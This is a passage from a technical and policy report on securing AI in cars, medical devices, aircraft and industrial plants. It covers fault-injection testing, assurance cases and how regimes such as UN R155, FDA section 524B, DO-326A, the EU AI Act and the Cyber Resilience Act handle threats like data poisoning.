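| The monitor | Keeps using the model and asks the driver to take over |
| Both, or the driver doesn't respond | Brakes steadily to a stop with hazard lights on |

Slowing from 100 to 58 km/h at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes about six seconds and 129 metres. During that time, the monitor can't detect obstacles far enough ahead to guarantee a stop on a wet road. Braking twice as hard halves the time and distance but increases the risk of a rear-end collision. The company could solve this with a longer-range sensor, or with a second detection system that doesn't use AI. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a fallback of this kind, with separate monitors for the AI and non-AI systems, so that a car can do more than make an emergency stop.

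An attacker can also trigger a degraded mode, so the company should ask what would happen if the whole fleet entered it at once in heavy traffic. Thousands of cars slowing to 58 km/h would cause long jams, but it would be far more dangerous if they stopped in their lanes.

### When safety and security conflict

The first conflict is over debug ports. Engineers need access to find out why a part failed, and investigators may need a car's recordings after a crash, but an attacker can use the same access. CCC's talk *Back in the Driver's Seat* describes how researchers took over Tesla's Autopilot computer by voltage glitching. One of their reasons was that its protections also kept outsiders from camera recordings that could help explain accidents.

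The company can resolve this by handling crash investigations and repairs separately. The car should write crash data to a signed log that an authorised investigator can read without a debug port. For repairs, the manufacturer can sign an unlock command that works on one car for one day. The computer should erase its secret keys before opening the port, and keep automated driving disabled until a workshop has locked the port again and restored the keys.

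The second conflict is between shutting down and carrying on. If a check fails while the car is parked, automated driving should stay off, since the driver can still drive manually or call for help. If the same check fails on the motorway, the car should enter the degraded mode.

A similar rule works for commands inside the car. If interference damages the authentication code on an emergency stop command from the monitor, the brake controller can request the message again. If this takes 10 milliseconds, a car at 100 km/h travels only 28 centimetres in that time. After three failures, the controller should start braking gently. An attacker who sends false messages can then make the car brake only gently.

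Urgent patches cause a third conflict. A change to braking software needs new tests and sometimes fresh approval, but attackers may already be using the flaw. Like the hospital, the company can apply temporary restrictions while it tests the patch. It should prepare and test these restrictions, such as switching off the car's internet connection or automatic driving, before the car goes on sale. If the network software is properly separate from the braking software, a patch to one shouldn't invalidate most of the evidence for the other.

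The company can also release the patch to a small group of cars first. If 1,000 cars each drive an hour a day, a fault that occurs on average once in 1,000 hours of driving has a 95% chance of appearing within three days. Rarer faults could still go undetected, so the company still needs the tests.

### Testing the design before and after manufacture

Evidence that a protection works has to come from the system itself, and Breier and Hou don't count a description of the protection. For an attack that could affect a whole fleet or defeat secure boot, and could cause major or severe harm, they ask for test results from hardware representative of the production model.

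Testing can start before the chip exists. Engineers can prove mathematically that a design always obeys a certain rule, or feed a simulated chip unusual inputs and look for failures. Finding a flaw at this stage can save the cost of remanufacturing the chip. Islam and colleagues warn that these methods scale poorly to large designs and generally can't test combinations of attacks.

AI can take over some of this work. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), Hasan, Hasan and colleagues used an automated AI workflow to examine one module of NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. The module passes configuration commands to the rest of the accelerator. The AI listed what needed protecting, described a threat and wrote the tests. In simulation, 30 of 31 requests reached other parts of the accelerator without any check that the sender was authorised. The remaining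 request went to an unused address that the test didn't monitor.

The workflow found a real weakness and traced it to a line of code that leaves the module permanently ready to accept requests. But all 30 requests demonstrate the same weakness. The command format has no field for the sender's identity, so the module couldn't distinguish an authorised sender from an attacker, and the test counted every forwarded request as a violation.

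The study also did not establish whether an attacker could reach the module in a finished product, where another circuit might block the request first. It used only simulation, with no mathematical proof. The team did not plant known flaws in the design, so we can't tell how many the AI would have missed. The car company could use such a tool to suggest tests, but engineers would still have to find out whether the entertainment system can send commands to the accelerator.

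Once the chip exists, tests can run at full speed, although engineers can see less of what happens inside. Fault-injection tests should target the decisions that matter most, such as the signature check, and record how often each kind of pulse succeeds. They need many attempts, because even if 1,000 pulses all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence. One attack that Breier and Hou describe used about 300,000 glitches over three days. At a success rate of 0.3%, about 900 of them would succeed.

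Engineers should also flip bits in the model's weights while the monitor is running to check whether the car still brakes. Penetration testers, who try to break in as an attacker would, can then look for routes the analysis missed. Islam and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on the testers' skill, particularly against new kinds of attack. The company should give the testers spare units and design documents, because a real attacker can buy the units and may eventually obtain the documents.

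Someone outside the design team should review all of this. The standards bodies behind ISO/SAE 21434 have been working on guidance for how thorough that review should be. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) lists two follow-on projects, one on assurance levels and one on verification. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) describes a draft with three assurance levels (basic, intermediate and advanced) that differ in the depth, formality and independence of the work. According to DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026), the document was still a draft in July 2026.

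### The assurance case

An assurance case brings the evidence together in a written argument. It states what the company claims about the car, the evidence for each claim and the assumptions that the evidence depends on. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step instead of reading thousands of test results and forming a general impression. For the braking computer, the main claims might look like this:

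| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives automatically only with an approved model | Fault-injection tests on both chips; inspection of the debug locks | A published attack on either chip |
| Corrupted weights can't prevent emergency braking | Bit-flip tests with the monitor running | A new model, memory chip or monitor |
| A stalled computer can't prevent emergency braking | Overload tests at every permitted speed | A new program on the main computer |
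| One deceived sensor can't cause hard braking at motorway speed | Track tests with mirrors and altered images | An attack that deceives two sensors together |

The last column matters because a car may stay on the road for 15 years. Breier and Hou recommend recording the assumption behind each decision to skip a test, and reopening the decision when the design changes or someone publishes a relevant attack. The company has to watch for such attacks for as long as it supports the car.

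The reviewer should also look for assumptions that several claims share. The second and third claims both depend on the monitor. If the monitor accepts software signed with the main computer's key, one stolen key could defeat both claims, even if every test result in the file is correct.

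## What regulators require in vehicles, medical devices, aircraft and industrial plants

The company in the last section can't sell its motorway car in Europe until a government authority accepts its evidence. Makers of medical devices and aircraft need approval too, but a factory operator can often install an AI system without asking a regulator. Most of the binding rules treat an AI model as ordinary software.

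### Vehicles

The main security rule for cars is UN Regulation 155, or R155. In the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The United States doesn't take part in the UN approval system and lets manufacturers certify their own cars.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires an approval authority to check both the manufacturer and each type of vehicle. The authority first examines how the manufacturer manages security across the company, and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then supply a risk assessment, a description of the protections, test results and an account of how it manages suppliers. The authority, or a testing organisation acting for it, also tests a sample of the protections on a real vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks.

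After approval, the manufacturer must watch for attacks until the last car of that type is out of use, and report at least once a year on whether the protections still work.

R155 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. The list includes all four threats to the motorway car in general terms: compromised updates, corrupted entertainment apps, overloaded systems and interference with sensors. The matching protections are just as general. For updates, R155 requires that "secure software update procedures shall be employed", but it doesn't set a minimum number of electromagnetic pulses that a signature check must withstand.

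The regulation does not mention AI, training data, weights or accelerators. Manufacturers must consider "any other relevant risk", so an authority could still ask how a company protects its training data, but the list includes nothing specific for the examiner to check.

UN Regulation 156 (R156) covers vehicle software updates. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, a manufacturer must always have evidence of what software each vehicle type is running and whether an update changes anything the authority approved. Authorities use an identification number for this, which UL Solutions says can be read from the car. R156 defines software as digital data and instructions, so new model weights count as an update even if no code changes. The manufacturer must record the update and protect its delivery, but R156 includes no test of whether the new model drives well.

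That question falls under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles described in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. The specification covers unsafe behaviour caused by wrong model outputs, design mistakes and random hardware errors, and it has a chapter on data. ISO presents it as a basis for the kind of safety argument described in the last section.

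It is less clear whether ISO/PAS 8800 also covers attacks. Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems* says the specification covers cybersecurity, but the official scope lists only the three causes above, none of which is a deliberate attack. A company should therefore use it alongside ISO/SAE 21434. According to ISO, the specification was already due for revision by February 2026.

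### Medical devices

In the United States, security has been a legal condition for selling many medical devices since Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. The section applies to "cyber devices", meaning devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack.

The device maker must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale. It must also show reasonable assurance that the device is secure and list its software components. The maker must release routine patches on a regular schedule, and must release patches for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.

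In its guidance, the FDA (2026) says medical device makers should submit a threat model, penetration test results and diagrams of the whole system, including one that shows how an attack could harm many patients at once. Makers should also rate how easily an attacker could exploit each flaw, because past data can't give a reliable probability of exploitation. The guidance is dated February 2026, but DLA Piper (2026) describes it as a minor update to match new quality system rules.

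According to Blue Goat Cyber's *FDA medical device cybersecurity updates*, the law requires the list of components, but the FDA only encourages makers to follow its recommended development process. In practice, a maker that ignores the recommendations has to persuade the FDA in some other way.

The duties in section 524B are not specific to AI. But in January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which lists data poisoning, model theft and inputs designed to fool a model as threats that makers should address.

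The FDA also has a procedure for planned changes to a model, called a predetermined change control plan. Suppose the maker of the hospital's X-ray software wrote such a plan before approval. The plan would describe the changes the maker expected to make, such as retraining the model on images from new scanners, and explain how it would test each new version and what harm a faulty one could do. If the FDA accepted the plan, the maker could release new versions that followed it without applying again.

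This lets makers correct a model quickly, but it makes protecting the training data more important. If the plan requires only that a new version find 95% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images, a model with a backdoor could pass. The plan should also require the signed data records described earlier and forbid the release of any version without them.

### Aircraft

Aircraft makers follow DO-326A, a security process that the industry published in 2014 and that is called ED-202A in Europe. The maker identifies which systems an attacker could reach and the worst effect an attack could have on the flight. It then chooses protections, tests them and gives the evidence to the aviation authority, which must approve the design.

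Since 2021, the certification rules of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have required large aeroplanes to resist deliberate electronic interference. DO-326A isn't law, but EASA accepts it as a way to show compliance. Companion documents cover detailed methods and security while aircraft are in service.

DO-326A was designed for attacks through data and electronic interfaces, and its definition of an attack excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic disturbance. It therefore would not cover the voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses that compromised car computers. This exclusion is easier to justify for an airliner, which is kept under guard and maintained by trained mechanics, than for a small drone that anyone can buy and open.

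The process also has nothing specific on training data or weights. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for AI in aviation, which cover machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since strengthened the legal basis for such rules. Since 27 July 2026, it has required the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account whenever it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

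### Industrial plants

There is no equivalent of type approval for AI in chemical plants or power stations. The most specific text on such AI is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US agency CISA and partners in several other countries published in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment.

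The four principles are to understand AI and its risks, to decide whether a plant needs it, to set up governance and testing, and to keep human oversight and fail-safes. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI instead of giving the AI permanent access to the network. Attackers who took over an AI service connected this way could give operators bad advice but couldn't open a valve directly.

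All of this is voluntary, and operators don't have to give anyone evidence that they follow it. Binding duties come from other laws. In the EU, the NIS2 directive requires operators of essential services to manage their security risks, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of control equipment.

### Two EU laws that cut across sectors

The clearest legal requirement to protect a model against attack is in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Where appropriate, their makers must guard against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to fool the model and attacks on confidentiality. Backup systems are one accepted way to achieve robustness, so the motorway car's independent monitor is the sort of measure the law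 covers.

The requirement isn't in force yet. The amendments of July 2026 delayed Article 15 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems. They delayed it from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside assessment under EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Most of its requirements apply from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Products must reach the market without known exploitable flaws, resist unauthorised access and receive security updates. An accelerator contains software, so the law applies to GPU makers too. A company selling a card vulnerable to a published Rowhammer attack would have to show that its remedies were good enough.

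One duty has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duty covers products the manufacturer no longer supports, although manufacturers don't have to search those products for flaws.

Both laws have exemptions, and together these leave the sectors in quite different positions.

| AI safety component in | AI Act, Article 15 | Cyber Resilience Act |
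|---|---|---|
| A car | Only through future vehicle rules | Exempt |
| A medical device | Directly, from August 2028, if the device needs outside assessment | Exempt |
| Certified aircraft equipment | Only through future aviation rules | Exempt |
| A factory machine | Through machinery rules due by August 2028 | From December 2027 |
| Control of power, gas, heating or water supply | Directly, from December 2027 | From December 2027 |

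The exemptions exist because cars, medical devices and aircraft have their own security rules. That is reasonable for ordinary software flaws, but it leaves carmakers with no direct legal duty to guard against poisoned training data, which is an attack on the model itself. The maker of a system that controls a water pump will soon have that duty.

Machinery was in the same group as medical devices until the July 2026 amendments moved it to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission now has to write matching AI requirements into machinery law. In December 2025, the Commission had also proposed moving medical devices, but the July amendments did not move them.

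SpringLex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* reproduces the rule that a high-risk AI system covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act. The maker avoids preparing two sets of cybersecurity evidence but must still prove accuracy and robustness separately. However, the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements suit software in general and don't name data poisoning, so an assessor who worked through them mechanically could approve a water-supply controller without checking where its training data came from.

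### The regimes compared

| Regime | Binding? | Part of the lifecycle | Independent assessment | Training data, weights and accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R155 | Yes, in countries that apply it | Development until the last car leaves the road | Approval authority, with some tests | None named |
| R156 | Yes, in countries that apply it | Every software update | Approval authority | None named, though weights count as software |
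| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Development and use of AI in the car | Not compulsory | Training data; hardware errors in general |
| Section 524B and FDA guidance | The law is; the guidance isn't | Design until the end of support | FDA reviews the evidence | None in the law; a 2025 draft names attacks on data and models |
| DO-326A | Through certification rules | Development, with a companion document for service | Aviation authority | None named |
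| Operational-technology principles | No | Purchase to operation | None | Data and models |
| AI Act, Article 15 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Whole life | Outside assessor for medical devices; often the maker itself elsewhere | Training data and pre-trained components |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes; most duties from December 2027 | Design until the end of support; reporting continues afterwards | The maker itself for most products | None in the main requirements, but accelerators count as products |

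None of these regimes has a specific test for an accelerator that calculates wrongly or leaks weights through its power use. The closest EU provision on weights is elsewhere in the AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. That duty addresses large-scale risks from those models and doesn't apply to a company training a small driving model.

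### A certified device with a remote model

The weakest point in all these regimes may be a device that relies on an AI model run by another company. Suppose a bedside monitor sends a patient's readings to another company's general-purpose language model and warns a nurse if the model predicts a cardiac arrest. The model's supplier then replaces it with a new version under the same name. The monitor's firmware is unchanged and its signature is still valid, but the hospital is now using a combination of monitor and model that nobody has assessed.

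In the United States, the monitor's maker has to decide whether a change needs a new FDA review, but it can't judge a change it doesn't know about. A predetermined change control plan doesn't help, because the maker can't promise how another company will retrain its model.

EU law deals with part of the problem. The high-risk rules apply even to AI supplied as a remote service, according to Commission guidelines reported by LexBlog. The maker and the model's supplier must also have a written agreement on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply. The July 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule. But a small device maker may struggle to get good terms from a large AI company, and the rule does not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

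Products under the Cyber Resilience Act have a similar gap. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024) excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. According to Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission's draft guidance applied this exclusion to general-purpose services from third parties. Thomas Murray explains that the final guidance treats such a service as an outside dependency or component, which the manufacturer has to vet. The manufacturer can check a supplier's security before signing a contract, but that doesn't give it control over later versions of the model.

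For cars, R155 requires manufacturers to consider risks from external systems. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the car's interaction with outside AI, but ISO states that developing that AI is out of scope.

The monitor's maker can close much of the gap itself. Its contract with the supplier should fix the model version and require notice of any change. The maker can also test the service on 300 stored cases every night. If a new version gets 1% of such cases wrong, the test has about a 95% chance of exposing at least one error. Attestation would be stronger evidence that the version hasn't changed, because the supplier's hardware could sign a report that includes the hash of the weights. The monitor also needs a simple alarm of its own, based on heart rate and oxygen level, that works when the service is down or wrong.

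### Old products and vanished makers

Not every product sold after the AI Act's new dates has to meet its requirements. If a maker lawfully sells the first unit of a medical AI system on 1 August 2028, it can keep selling the same design without meeting Article 15 until it makes a significant design change. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. Medical-device law still applies, but a maker who wants to avoid the new rules has a reason to launch early and not change the design significantly.

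Cars can stay in use after their manufacturer has lost interest in them. Under R155, the authority's main sanction is to withdraw approval for a vehicle type, which stops the company from selling more of that type. This is a weak threat once production has ended. If the company goes bankrupt, nobody may be left to watch for attacks or sign updates. Germany asked in May 2026 what happens to safety when a manufacturer ceases operations, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks the UN's vehicle rules. Regulators could require manufacturers to deposit their code, signing keys and some money with a trusted third party, though the deposited keys would also need protection.

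### Compliance without security

Critics often say companies can satisfy rules like these with documents and still sell insecure products. This criticism applies to R155 because it sets few measurable levels. Suppose the car company still wants to fuse a P-256 key into its 2027 chip. R155 calls for cryptography in line with "consensus standards", and P-256 is in a published standard, even though it may already be much weaker than cryptographers thought.

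The regulation's list of threats includes algorithms that are about to become obsolete, so the authority could object to their use. The manufacturer also has to confirm every year that its protections still work, and the authority can order it to fix those that don't. But a chip's boot ROM can't be changed once the chip is made, so the authority has to object before then.

Regulators have reasons for writing general rules. The Cyber Resilience Act deliberately sets technology-neutral objectives, and a 2020 rule requiring P-256 by name would now do harm. Under R155, approval authorities also have to share their assessment methods and minimum performance levels, so that a lax authority is easier to notice. A May 2026 proposal, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026), would allow approval only if the same authority had assessed both the company and the vehicle, so the authority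 testing the vehicle would know the company's weaknesses first-hand.

These replies justify letting manufacturers choose the algorithm, but not exempting them from reporting test results. A regulator could require a manufacturer to report how many fault-injection attempts its signature check survived without telling it how to build the check.

Article 15 has a similar weakness, because "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) found shortcomings in the article's wording and a gap between its legal terms and those of machine-learning research. To a researcher, robustness can mean coping with images from an unfamiliar scanner or with images that an attacker has altered, and a model can do well at one and badly at the other. The EU expects technical standards to supply the detail. One of the main reasons it postponed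 the requirements was that the standards were late, and companies would have had to spend money without knowing what would count as enough. That is a reasonable argument for delaying paperwork, but systems can still be attacked before the standards arrive.

In the United States, companies also face a financial penalty for poor security. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) connects the FDA's requirements with the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that deceive the government to get paid. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold systems with security flaws to federal agencies. The government argued that it didn't need to prove anyone had exploited the flaws. The risk of such claims gives companies a reason to make sure their security documents are accurate.

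### Slow approval of patches

The other frequent complaint is that the approval process delays urgent repairs to flaws that attackers may already be exploiting. Under R155, a manufacturer must notify the authority of changes that affect a vehicle's cybersecurity, and the authority can ask for new tests. The regulation sets no deadline for the authority to respond. In aviation, a change to approved software can take months of testing.

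The FDA rejects part of this criticism. It has told manufacturers that it doesn't usually need to review a change made solely to strengthen security, so a maker who blames the FDA for a missing patch is often wrong. R156 lets a car company release an update without a new approval if the update doesn't affect anything the authority approved. EASA allows approved design companies to sign off on minor changes themselves.

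These exceptions work best when designers have kept the network software separate from the brakes, as recommended for the motorway car.

A poisoned model is harder to replace under any of these exceptions, because retraining removes the weakness but also changes how the device behaves. The X-ray software's maker could release a clean version quickly only if its change plan already covered that kind of retraining. The plan should therefore include a way to return to an older approved model in an emergency, with tests that the maker has already run.
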